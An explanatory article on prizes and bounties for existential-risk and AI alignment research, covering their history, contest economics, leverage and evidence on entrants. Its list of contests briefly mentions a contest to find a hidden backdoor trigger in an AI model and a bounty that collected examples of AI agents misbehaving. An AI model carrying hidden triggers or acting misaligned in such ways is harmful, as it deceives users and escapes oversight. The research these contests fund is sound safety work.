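# Prizes for research on existential risk: how they work and when they fail

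## What research prizes are and why they were proposed for existential risk

A research prize is money that a sponsor pays for a result. Most research funding instead pays people to look for a result, whether or not they find one. Governments and learned societies have offered prizes for centuries. The best-known early case is the British Longitude Prize of 1714, for a way to work out a ship's position at sea. People who worry about existential risk have proposed prizes for research on it since at least 2011.

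An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Examples include a pandemic that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Most prizes for existential risk research so far have gone to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that these systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. It also warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones.

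Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* summarises the standard economic argument that research in general needs special funding because knowledge is a public good. Once someone shares an idea, rivals can copy it cheaply, so its originator captures only part of its value and the market produces too few ideas. Patents partly correct this for inventions that people will buy.

Research on existential risk is even harder to fund through the market, because it often produces an argument, a proof or a warning, which leaves little to patent or sell. The benefit is a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe, which goes to everyone whether they paid or not. Many of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot pay, donate or vote. A company can charge its customers for a more reliable AI system, but it can't charge everyone else for helping to prevent a disaster. The money therefore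 has to come largely from governments and donors, who must decide how to distribute it.

### The main kinds of prize

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a literature review for the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that there is no agreed way to classify prizes. The simplest way is to group them by when the sponsor sets the terms.

An **inducement prize** is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for meeting a stated goal. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft into space twice within two weeks. Competitors are called entrants, and the stated test that decides whether they get paid is called the winning condition. A **recognition prize**, such as the Nobel Prize, rewards completed work that was not done to meet the prize's terms.

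A **bounty** is a small inducement prize that the sponsor pays for each acceptable item. Software companies pay bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. Online forums use the word more loosely. Alignment Forum's *Bounties (closed)* applies it to payment for any one-off task, and notes that people often say "prize" when a competition decides who gets the money. The forum's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* includes a call for awkward software bugs and another for hard tasks to test AI agents on.

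A **retroactive prize** is a recognition prize that a sponsor gives regularly, so that researchers come to expect payment for good work. Annual best-paper awards are similar, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, favoured something much larger. *Proposal for an AI Safety Prize* quotes him on "promising to pay big money retrospectively for good work". The Corrigibility Research Fund is a current attempt at this. (A corrigible AI system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, the fund's manager, Harms (2026), describes two rounds of awards for existing research and hopes that later ones will become "regular, predictable, and large". He concedes that the first awards were more ad hoc than he would like and represent only his own judgement.

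A **grant** is money that a funder pays before the work is done, based on a proposal. National science agencies support university laboratories this way. AISI launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research, in July 2025, and its first round went to 60 recipients.

### Push and pull funding

Economists call grants "push" funding and inducement prizes "pull" funding. Push funding pays for effort, whether or not it produces results. Kudymowa and colleagues describe pull funding as guaranteeing a reward for an achievement that meets set criteria.

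A donor with $1 million who wants a proof of some theorem could use push or pull funding. Under push funding, the donor reads proposals and gives $100,000 to each of ten mathematicians, who keep the money even if they all fail. Under pull funding, the donor publishes the theorem and promises $1 million for a correct proof. If nobody finds one, the donor still has the $1 million and the mathematicians who tried have worked unpaid.

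A prize shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the researchers. It also changes how researchers are chosen. A grant-maker has to guess at the outset which applicant is most capable, and applicants know things about their own abilities and methods that they can't easily prove. A prize sponsor doesn't have to guess, because people who think they can solve the problem put themselves forward. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety, arguing that a prize suits cases where the funder knows the goal but not how to reach it, or who is best placed to work that out.

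Some schemes are harder to classify. In an advance market commitment, a donor promises to buy a fixed quantity of a product, such as a vaccine, at a fixed price. This is pull funding, but the donor pays per unit instead of in a lump sum, usually to get the product made as well as invented. To Kudymowa and colleagues, the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges seem to be a hybrid, because the foundation gives grants for selected proposals and, in at least some cases, lets grantees apply for more funding once they have results.

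Retroactive prizes are pull funding only if researchers expect them. A surprise award can't have motivated the work it rewards, though it may motivate later work if someone keeps funding such awards. A founder of Impact Markets, a project that tried to arrange retroactive payments, recalls in *Retroactive funding for alignment* that the team spent about two years on the idea and could find no more funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founders had financed a good deal of work on existential risk.

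### The 2011 proposal

The case for using prizes on existential risk appeared in 2011 in a short post titled *Has SIAI/FHI considered putting up prizes for contributions to important problems?* on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and FHI was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They were two of the very few organisations then working on existential risk. The author had been looking for a way to ease what the post calls LessWrong's "public goods problem".

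The post credits prizes with three effects, in about a line each:

- They change what the public thinks is important and possible. The author had the scientific and mathematical public in mind, and hoped that a prize would make existential risk look like a serious topic.
- They draw submissions from non-traditional sources, meaning people whom a funder in the field would not have known to ask.
- They mobilise resources that already exist. The post's example is researchers who use their grants to try to win a prize, so that the sponsor gets work that somebody else has paid for.

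A prize could do one of these things without the others. For example, a contest might attract a hundred people new to the field without changing the scientific public's opinion.

The author then suggested three prizes, including one for reflective decision theory. A decision theory is a formal account of how an agent should choose between actions, and a reflective one would also cover an agent that can reason about, and perhaps rewrite, its own way of choosing. The author thought the winning condition could be fairly objective, with a list of problems the theory must handle well and some judging. This prize would be called the Good Prize, after the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about machines that design better machines.

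Another suggested prize was for contributions to a theory of "Friendliness", SIAI's term at the time for the property of an AI whose goals are good for people. Most researchers would now class this as alignment. The author admitted that the criteria were fuzzier and that the prize would need especially respected and trusted judges. The same applied to the last suggestion, a prize for contributions to understanding existential risks.

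The author who proposed the decision theory prize warned that SIAI and FHI might not want such a theory to be public, in which case a prize would be a bad idea. A sponsor has to advertise the problem to attract entrants, and the losers keep their work and can publish it wherever they like. A grant-maker can at least ask for discretion.

The author also admitted having only just read up on prizes, and told readers to discount the excitement. When a commenter recommended a book arguing that rewards weaken people's motivation, the author replied that this had "reduced my unjustified enthusiasm" and wondered whether more specific prizes, such as the one for decision theory, would do better. Another commenter mentioned that SIAI had already tried some prizes, including one the year before. Forum members were also running small prizes of their own. GreaterWrong's *Bounties (closed)*, a catalogue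 of LessWrong posts, lists an August 2011 post in which a user announced the winner of a prize for a literature review on spaced repetition, a memorisation technique.

In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours on a preliminary study of a much larger prize for alignment research, worth tens of millions of dollars or more. The highest figure discussed was $1 billion. The hoped-for benefits were similar to those of 2011: more hours of research, attention from prominent mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, and prestige for the field. The earlier worry about secrecy had broadened into a concern that a famous prize could popularise dangerous ideas about AI or encourage outsiders to make AI systems more capable instead of safer.

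### The growth of large prizes

The 2011 post appeared when prizes in general were popular. Patents and research grants had replaced them in the early twentieth century, but according to Challenge Works, which has run more than 100 prizes, they have made a strong return since the 1990s. In 2010, the US Congress authorized every federal agency to run prize competitions.

The best figures on the change come from a data set of 219 prizes worth at least $100,000 each, which the consultancy McKinsey compiled in 2009. Kudymowa and colleagues report that the total value of these prizes had grown exponentially since 1970, and that sponsors had launched more than 60 of them since 2000. Before 1991, inducement prizes, which set targets, made up 3% of the total value, and recognition prizes, which honour past work, made up the other 97%. From 1991 to 2007, the inducement share was 78%. These percentages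 depend on which prizes McKinsey found, and because they measure money rather than the number of prizes, a few very large prizes could change them substantially.

In 2022, Kudymowa and colleagues looked for later data on whether the shift had continued and found none, but they suspected it had because prizes were getting so much media coverage. The newer figures cover only the American federal government. *Celebrating Record Years in Prize Competitions and Citizen Science* (Kempe 2024) reports 251 federal competitions in the fiscal years 2021 and 2022, with purses totalling $194,370,475, more than in any earlier reporting period. The total purse rose another 46% in fiscal 2023, according to the *FY23 Year In Review* of Challenge.gov, the government's website for such contests. *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts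 607 federal competitions between 2020 and 2025.

That last count averages about 100 a year, compared with roughly 125 a year in Kempe's period. The two counts come from different records, so the difference may not reflect a real change, but together they are better evidence of growth in the money than of growth in the number of contests. Neither can be used to update McKinsey's 78%, because neither compares inducement prizes with recognition prizes.

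Prizes remain a small part of research funding. In *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), a National Academies workshop summary, speakers noted that federal agencies still used them rarely compared with contracts and grants. But individual prizes can be very large. One current contest, for treatments that keep people healthy in old age, is worth $101 million, according to XPRIZE's *News + Insights*.

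### Existential-risk prizes, 2017–2026

Sponsors in this field have offered much smaller sums. Several of the contests below are listed in *Bounty (closed)*, a catalogue on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

- **2017–2019:** AI Alignment Prize, for alignment work of any kind; four rounds, whose payouts in LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* add up to $60,000, although the same page gives the total as $50,000.
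- **2022:** ELK prize, for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows; $274,000 to 32 winners, according to LessWrong.
- **2022:** AI Safety Arguments Competition, for short arguments about the risks of AI; $20,000.
- **2022:** Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones; a pool of $250,000.
- **2022:** Legal Priorities Project writing competition, on how cost-benefit analysis should treat existential and catastrophic risks.
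- **2022:** AI Worldview Prize, from the FTX Future Fund, for arguments that would change the fund's views about AI.
- **2022–2023:** AI Alignment Awards, for work on corrigibility and on AI systems that learn the wrong goal in training; $100,000.
- **2023:** AI Worldviews Contest, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for essays bearing on its views about AI; first prizes of $50,000 and second prizes of $37,500.
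- **2024:** Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy; $25,000, in the Alignment Forum listing.
- **By July 2026:** A contest by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to find the hidden trigger in an AI model; $50,000, as OscarD reports.
- **2026:** Corrigibility Research Fund prizes, for existing research; $27,000 in July and, as Harms announced, $48,000 in September.

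## How a prize mobilises money and working time

According to the 2011 post, prizes mobilise resources that already exist. The usual measure is leverage, the value of the entrants' own spending and time divided by the prize money. A $100,000 prize that leads people to do $300,000 worth of work has a leverage of 3. Sponsors hope for leverage well above 1, but in the simplest economic model of a contest it is slightly below 1.

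### The basic contest model

Suppose n people compete for a prize of V dollars. Each decides how much to spend, counting an hour of work at what it could have earned elsewhere. An entrant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, so someone who accounts for a quarter of it has a one-in-four chance. The entrants are identical and risk-neutral. Risk-neutral people care only about the average outcome, so they would pay up to $100 for a one-in-ten chance of $1,000. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to analyse lobbying.

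If one entrant spends x and the others together spend Y, that entrant's expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x

Each extra dollar raises the chance of winning by less than the dollar before it. The entrant stops at the point where one more dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which is where VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Since the entrants are identical, they all spend the same amount, and Y = (n − 1)x. Putting that into the equation gives:

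- spending by each entrant: V(n − 1)/n²
- spending by all entrants together: V(n − 1)/n

With a $100,000 prize and five entrants, each spends $16,000, for a total of $80,000. With 50 entrants, each spends only $1,960, but the total rises to $98,000. The total can't exceed $100,000, because nobody in the model enters expecting to lose money, and the entrants together can expect to win only the prize. Each entrant's expected profit falls from $4,000 with five entrants to $40 with 50.

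Real contests seem to follow at least part of this pattern. Kudymowa and colleagues describe an analysis of 10,000 software competitions in which people worked harder when they had fewer competitors.

Leverage can exceed 1 if winning brings something besides the cash, such as a job offer, a reputation or new customers. If these benefits are worth W and the purse is V, n entrants compete for V + W. Their total spending is (V + W)(n − 1)/n, which exceeds the purse when W is greater than V/(n − 1). For the $100,000 prize, W has to exceed $25,000 with five entrants but only about $2,040 with 50, so even a modest career benefit pushes leverage past 1 in a large contest. Reaching 10 is much harder, because 50 entrants will do $1 million worth of work for a $100,000 purse only if winning is worth about $920,000 on top of the cash.

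Leverage can also be high because entrants give up little by spending time on the contest. Suppose a university pays a researcher $60 an hour, but the researcher enjoys the problem and gives up only $20 worth of other benefits for each hour spent on it. A contest among such researchers produces work worth three times what the formula gives, if the work is valued at what the university pays. The grant-funded researchers in the 2011 post are in this position.

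### Evidence on leverage

Kudymowa and colleagues looked for measurements and found claims that prizes draw in between 2 and 50 times the purse:

- Competitors for the $10 million Ansari X Prize spent at least $100 million by one estimate, and 40 times the purse by another.
- The Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge brought in $20 million for a purse of $2 million.
- Entrants in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the US military's research agency, spent 50 times the purse.
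- In NASA's Centennial Challenges, the prize was about a third of what it cost to win.
- The Shell Springboard Prize had a return of between 200% and 900%.

The reviewers guess, with 80% confidence, that an average inducement prize of at least $100,000 draws in 2 to 10 times its purse. They had not checked the underlying figures and suspected that people had calculated them in different ways. That seems right, since the two estimates for the Ansari prize are far apart and measure different things. NASA's figure covers only the cost of winning, so it leaves out what the losers spent, and Shell's compares entrants' spending with the cost of running the whole competition instead of with the purse. The reviewers also point out that researchers are less likely to study a prize that attracted little interest, which would bias the published figures upwards.

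A bigger difficulty for existential risk prizes is that most of these contests were for spacecraft and vehicles. The reviewers quote Thomas Kalil, who explained in 2006 that the extra money comes from companies that want publicity, sponsors who might otherwise back a yacht race, and rich people who want to be part of something historic. Kalil added that most areas of science and technology are unlikely to attract such interest. Few companies would sponsor a proof about corrigibility for the publicity.

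The sponsor also spends more than the purse. Jim English, who wrote a book on cultural prizes, told McKinsey that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 or more a year to run properly, including publicity, nominations and administration. A prize with those costs and a leverage of 5 would bring in $250,000 of other people's work, half of what the sponsor spent.

Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause more innovation. In it, the economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) examined the annual competitions for new agricultural technology that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939, offering medals and more than £1 million in cash. They collected data on nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries and tested whether more prizes went with more patents, their proxy for innovation. In one version of the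 analysis, each additional medal went with an 8% increase in patents.

Brunt and colleagues also found that medals were a stronger incentive than money, and that developing the technology cost about three times the cash on offer. This fits the contest model if a medal was worth a lot to its winner, presumably because it helped sell machines. There were about 7.5 entries per award, so if the cost figure covers all the entrants, the formula gives a W of roughly two and a half times the cash.

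Kudymowa and colleagues trust the direction of the result but doubt that evidence from Victorian farm machinery says much about modern prizes. Some of the other studies they reviewed found that cash increased innovation, while others did not. They see only a weak link between the size of a reward and what people produce, and advise sponsors to spend on prestige instead. That is difficult in a new field, which has little prestige to give. An organiser of the AI Alignment Prize conceded that it was hard to offer more prestige without already having some.

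### Money paid per entry

Nobody has measured leverage for the contests on AI alignment, because nobody has recorded how long the entrants worked. The number of entries and the money paid are public for several of these contests, and dividing the money by the number of entries gives the average payout per entry.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the AI Alignment Prize. The first round drew over 40 entries, and the organisers tripled the planned purse of $5,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). The second drew 37 entries, and they raised the purse again, from $10,000 to $15,000 (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*). The summer round drew 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and the last drew 10 entries (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement AI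 alignment prize round 4 winners*).

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and paid for 56 of them, including 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Palisade Research's Misalignment Bounty collected examples of AI agents misbehaving. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) lists one award of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250, a total of $3,750.

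| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, Nov–Dec 2017 | over 40 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| AI Alignment Prize, Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 |
| AI Alignment Prize, Apr–June 2018 | 12 participants | $10,000 | $833 |
| AI Alignment Prize, July–Dec 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize, Jan–Feb 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Misalignment Bounty, Aug–Sept 2025 | 295 | $3,750 | $13 |

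The AI Alignment Awards would fall somewhere in the middle. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* reports 118 submissions, five honourable mentions of $1,000 each and seven prizes of between $5,000 and $16,000 each, so the contest paid between about $340 and $990 per entry.

Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell from more than 40 to 10 while the payment per entry rose more than fivefold. Payment per entry is the payout divided by the number of entries, so it rises automatically when fewer people enter. Entrants also couldn't know it in advance. They could go only by the announced minimum ($5,000 for the first round and $10,000 for each of the others) and the results of earlier rounds. These figures therefore don't show that money put people off.

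The counts are also not quite comparable. The summer figure is the number of people, who could each submit several pieces. For the last round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev limited everyone to one entry and allowed five and a half months instead of two and a half. Ten long entries may also contain more work than 40 short ones. One of the winners in the last round was a sequence of posts by two researchers. In the contest model, each person also works harder when there are fewer rivals.

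The figures are still hard to explain if cash was the main attraction. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, a shrinking contest should correct itself, because anyone who enters has a better chance of winning. Doubling the minimum purse and thinning out the competition should both have brought people in, and over four rounds they didn't. (The organisers thought that novelty had drawn many of the early entrants.)

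The Misalignment Bounty is an even clearer case. It received the most entries in the table and paid by far the least. Someone who spent two hours on a submission earned about $6 an hour on average. If entrants' time was worth $30 an hour, the bounty's leverage was above 1 as long as the average submission took more than 25 minutes. It probably did, because entrants had to write a prompt and a description and package them in a self-contained software environment so that Palisade could rerun the test.

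Ease of entry may matter more than the size of the prize. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an EA Forum post, recommended that contest partly because it required little background knowledge and asked for a single "move and counter-move" instead of a solution to a huge open problem. The Alignment Research Center had also published examples of such moves.

Entrants' remarks suggest that much of their motivation came from something other than the money. Tom Everitt, who shared the top award in early 2018, agreed with an earlier winner that the recognition mattered more than the money. Another LessWrong user said that the prize had prompted some real effort on alignment and was "confident it's not about the money". The user guessed that the contest had made it clear that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs.

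Alexander Turner, who won $2,500 in the summer of 2018, is one of the few entrants to have said how long the work took. He spent five to ten hours a week on one post, on and off over a few months, and about 13 hours on a follow-up. If "a few months" means 12 weeks, his winnings came to between $19 and $34 an hour. He also used the work for a research application and a university statistics project.

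### The cost of an hour of research

The preliminary 2022 study at Rethink Priorities tried to price the research time that a very large alignment prize would buy. It used as a benchmark the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

The researcher started with an outside guess that people had spent 1 million hours on one of the problems, P versus NP, and multiplied it by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years. The researcher then supposed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would be one-fortieth as attractive, which gives 175,000 hours. That would add about 5% to the study's estimate of 3.1 million hours ever spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would then come to about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize to about $570.

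The researcher gave a 5% chance to a more optimistic scenario in which the prize would be a quarter as attractive as the mathematical prizes. In that case, it would buy 1.75 million hours of work, at $570 or $57 an hour.

All of this depends on a weak benchmark. One million hours is a guess, and multiplying it by seven assumes that people worked equally hard on every problem. The larger mistake is to credit the hours to the prize. Mathematicians had been working on the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, for more than 140 years before anyone offered $1 million for it. After receiving comments, the researcher accepted that the Millennium problems have a standing among mathematicians that an alignment prize would lack, and that this should lower the estimate, but didn't say by how much.

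Dividing the purse by the hours worked is also misleading, because a sponsor pays the purse only if somebody wins. For the benchmark, the Clay Institute's Millennium Prizes, the same method divides $7 million by 7 million hours and gives $1 an hour. But by 2022 the institute had paid solvers nothing, because only one problem had been solved and Grigori Perelman, who solved it, turned the money down.

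The contest model can be adjusted for this. If the probability that anyone meets the winning condition is p, entrants compete for an average of pV, and their total spending stays just below that. At $100 an hour, 175,000 hours of work is worth $17.5 million, which is 1.75% of $1 billion. So the estimate makes sense if entrants think the chance that anyone will collect is slightly less than 2%. A sponsor who agreed with them would expect to pay $17.5 million on average, or about $100 an hour, and would pay the full $1 billion only for a solution.

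The sponsor also has to keep $1 billion available for years, and can't spend it on anything else during that time. The researcher expected that never paying out would also do some damage to the sponsor's reputation.

The researcher doubted that cutting the prize from $1 billion to $100 million would greatly reduce the number of submissions, and considered a case in which the smaller prize kept 80% of the benefit. For the basic model to produce that result, winning would have to be worth $3.5 billion to the winner on top of the cash. A more plausible explanation is that a limited number of people are capable of working on the problem, and a prize far below $1 billion would already attract them. If so, most of the $1 billion would produce no extra work.

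### Why people stay out

The entrants in the model will take any bet with a positive average return, but most people won't. Suppose someone with $20,000 in savings considers entering the five-person contest for $100,000. Competing costs $16,000 and the expected profit is $4,000, but four times out of five this person will lose and have only $4,000 left. Economists often represent caution about money with a logarithmic utility function, in which doubling your wealth is worth the same to you however much you start with. On that assumption, entering is as bad for this person as a certain loss of more than $12,000. For someone with $500,000 in savings, the same bet is as good as a certain gain of about $2,500, so the contest selects for wealth as well as ability.

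Peter Wildeford, who worked at Rethink Priorities, put this problem on a short list of reasons why prizes fail. Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, gives five:

- The prize is too small to be worth an entrant's while on average.
- Even when it is large enough on average, people are cautious with their own money, and Wildeford thinks they are right to be.
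- Many people have no savings to live on while they try to win.
- Sponsors believe they have explained what they want when they haven't, so entrants waste their time.
- An entrant may do good work and find that the sponsor judges it differently from how they expected.

The AI Alignment Prize had at least two of these problems. With 40 equally matched entrants, the $5,000 originally on offer was worth an average of $125 to each, or about two and a half hours of work at $50 an hour. After the results came out, one reader wrote that it "had not occurred to me that blog posts might count".

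Wildeford's main remedy is for sponsors to calculate what an entrant can expect to earn, set the prize money accordingly and be ready to raise it. Sponsors should also spend time beforehand working out what they want and how they will judge entries. For entrants who can't afford the risk, Wildeford suggests start-up money, payments for reaching milestones, and many small prizes for honourable mentions.

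These remedies have drawbacks. To give start-up money, a sponsor must pick capable teams in advance, which prizes are meant to avoid. Splitting the purse into many small awards may make the entries less original. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a field experiment with 184 people in which a winner-takes-all software contest produced more novel work than one with several prizes. In an analysis of 260 contests on a commercial platform, winner-takes-all contests also produced more novel work, but people who had won nothing put less effort into the next contest. Small prizes therefore look more useful to a sponsor who plans to run a series of contests.

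An entrant can lose reputation as well as money. One commenter on Wildeford's post said that the possible harm to her reputation and self-esteem from publishing something poor outweighed the chance of winning. She had entered one contest where most people wouldn't see her work and, she thought, none where they would. Another commenter replied that the effect could be the opposite for people without an established reputation, because they have more to gain from being noticed. That would make public contests better at attracting newcomers than established researchers.

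### The hidden labour of the losers

Entrants do most of the work. Another commenter on Wildeford's post estimated how much work went into the Cause Exploration Prizes, a 2022 contest in which Open Philanthropy asked for essays on problems it might fund. The commenter counted 143 entries and guessed that each took about 27 hours to research and write, and 1.4 hours to judge. This comes to about 4,060 hours, or two years of full-time work, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.6 years. By these guesses, the sponsor supplied about 200 of those hours.

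Many of the entrants were already part of the effective altruism movement or close to it, so some of those two years of work replaced other work that the sponsor presumably also valued. This makes the contest's high leverage less of an advantage. The commenter still didn't think the contest was a mistake, because some of the hours would not have gone to anything useful, and one person hired for two years might not have done as well. Others replied that the question was important enough to justify two years of work, and that 143 people bring a range of views that a single researcher can't.

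A commenter on the LessWrong post *The efficiency of prizes* also raised an ethical complaint, comparing research contests to clients who ask several artists for a design and pay only the artist whose design they like best. The client gets a better design, but most of the artists work a day unpaid. The complaint is weaker when the losing work is still useful. An essay on a neglected problem stays online for other funders to read, but forty failed attempts at the same proof may be of little use to anyone.

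### Whether rewards weaken motivation

The commenter who recommended a book against rewards in 2011 was drawing on an old argument in psychology that rewards can weaken intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. In a typical experiment, people work on interesting puzzles, and the experimenter pays some of them. The experimenter then leaves everyone alone with the puzzles and times how long they carry on. If the people who were paid give up sooner, payment seems to have made them less interested in the puzzles themselves.

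Psychologists have pooled these experiments several times and reached different conclusions. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 and found that rewards generally did no harm, except for material rewards that people expected and got for doing the task, however well they did it. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 and found that expected material rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, even when the reward depended on performance. Praise increased that time.

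Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) reviewed 40 years of studies and found that incentives were the better predictor of how much work people produced, while intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of its quality. If this applies to prizes, a prize would attract more entries but not improve their quality.

The puzzle experiments measure what people do after the payments stop. Their results matter if the sponsor hopes that entrants will stay in the field for years, but a sponsor who needs a single theorem can ignore them.

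One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that experiments on puzzles that take a minute or two apply to problems that take months, where just getting people's attention matters a lot. Another thought the problem was the size of the prize. A $1 million prize, they thought, would paralyse entrants, who would think about the money and assume that too many others were competing. A prize worth less than the work would let people tell themselves that they were doing it out of interest, and would still assure outsiders that somebody meant to read their submissions.

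The finding on praise also suggests giving entrants feedback on their work, which is cheaper than increasing the prize money. An early entrant to the AI Alignment Prize wrote that comments which engaged with the work could be almost more rewarding than money, and Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano were already emailing feedback to some entrants.

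## How open contests reach people outside the field

The 2011 post's second claim was that prizes draw submissions from people a funder wouldn't have known to ask. The argument has four premises:

1. The best solution may come from someone the sponsor can't name in advance.
2. An open call reaches that person, who decides to enter.
3. Only the best entry matters, so bad entries do little harm.
4. The sponsor can tell which entry is best.

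The Longitude Prize is the classic example. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged it, was sure that only an astronomical method could work, so a grant-maker who took his advice would have funded astronomers. The practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009, *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*).

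### The best of many entries

The third premise explains why a sponsor might want hundreds of entries when most will be poor. Suppose the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with quality measured in standard deviations above or below the average. If Φ(x) is the chance that one entry falls below x, the chance that all n entries do is Φ(x)ⁿ. The expected quality of the best entry follows from that:

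| Entries | Expected quality of the best | Gain from ten times as many entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

Each tenfold increase in entries raises the expected quality of the best entry by less than the one before, but gives the judges ten times as much to read. If judging takes 1.4 hours per entry, a guess made for the Cause Exploration Prizes, going from 100 entries to 1,000 adds 1,260 hours of judging and raises the expected quality of the best entry by 0.73 standard deviations.

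Variety among entrants helps more than numbers. Suppose the quality of entries is normally distributed, and outsiders' entries are one standard deviation worse than insiders' on average. If both groups vary equally, it takes 100 outsiders to match ten insiders. The expected best entry is then 1.51 insider standard deviations above the insiders' average for the outsiders, and 1.54 for the insiders. If outsiders' entries vary twice as much, ten outsiders are enough to beat the ten insiders, with an expected best of 2.08. So a sponsor should look for people who will try different things from the insiders and from one another, because a thousand newcomers who read the same introduction and have the same idea add little more than one would.

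### Solvers from distant fields

The best-known evidence for the first two premises comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash for solutions to scientific problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from 26 firms, most of which had failed to solve them in their own laboratories. InnoCentive's staff helped each firm write a two- or three-page statement of the problem and the criteria for success, then sent a notice to up to 80,000 registered scientists. The average prize was about $30,000. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had written them.

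On average, 241 people opened a problem's full statement and ten submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved, or about 30%, though their own staff had failed to solve them. Solved problems had drawn an average of 17 submissions, compared with seven for unsolved ones. This is consistent with the table above, although easier problems may also attract more entries.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the 993 people who had submitted something and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). With other factors held constant, Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each step away from the solver's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. In one case, a firm couldn't explain an odd result in a toxicology study, even after consulting outside specialists. A protein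 crystallographer solved it with methods common in her own field.

This finding falls short of proving that outsiders solve problems better, though it is often cited as proof. The 3.3% is significant only at the 10% level, and the correlation between distance and winning in the raw survey data is only 0.09. The average rating was 2.9, so most entrants were working fairly close to their own fields. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to enter, presumably because they thought they knew something useful. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect the benefit to reverse beyond some distance.

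The firms had also already tried the obvious approaches, which left more room for unusual ones. The outsiders InnoCentive found were mostly experts who could apply a method from one field to another. About 65% of respondents had doctorates, and 72.5% of the winners had based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed.

The survey also found that women who entered were more likely to win than men. Among those who replied, 7 of the 32 women had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that many able women had been shut out of the inner circles of science and so brought a different perspective. They also offer a simpler explanation, that women entered only when they were very confident. Either way, a list of established researchers would probably have missed some of these winners.

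### More rivals, less effort

The table assumes that people work equally hard however many rivals they have. The contest model in the previous section predicts that each person will work less hard as the number of rivals grows. A larger contest could therefore improve the best entry, because more people try, or worsen it, because each person puts in less effort.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects at TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their programs. TopCoder divided the hundreds of people in each event into virtual rooms of up to 20, where they competed mainly against others in the same room. Because some people signed up but didn't appear, and numbers rarely divided evenly, some rooms had 15 competitors and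 others 20, all working on the same problems. That variation was close to random, so the researchers could treat it as an experiment. They had 9,661 observations, each of one room working on one of 645 problems.

Each additional competitor lowered the room's average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The benefit of another attempt roughly offset the loss of effort.

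The balance depended on the problem. TopCoder's designers classified problems by the areas of knowledge they drew on, such as geometry or graph theory. About half needed only one area and could be solved by a standard method. In one of these, contestants had to calculate how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge reaching a given distance over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another problem, about passing and shooting in a three-a-side basketball game, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 wrote a program that passed the tests.

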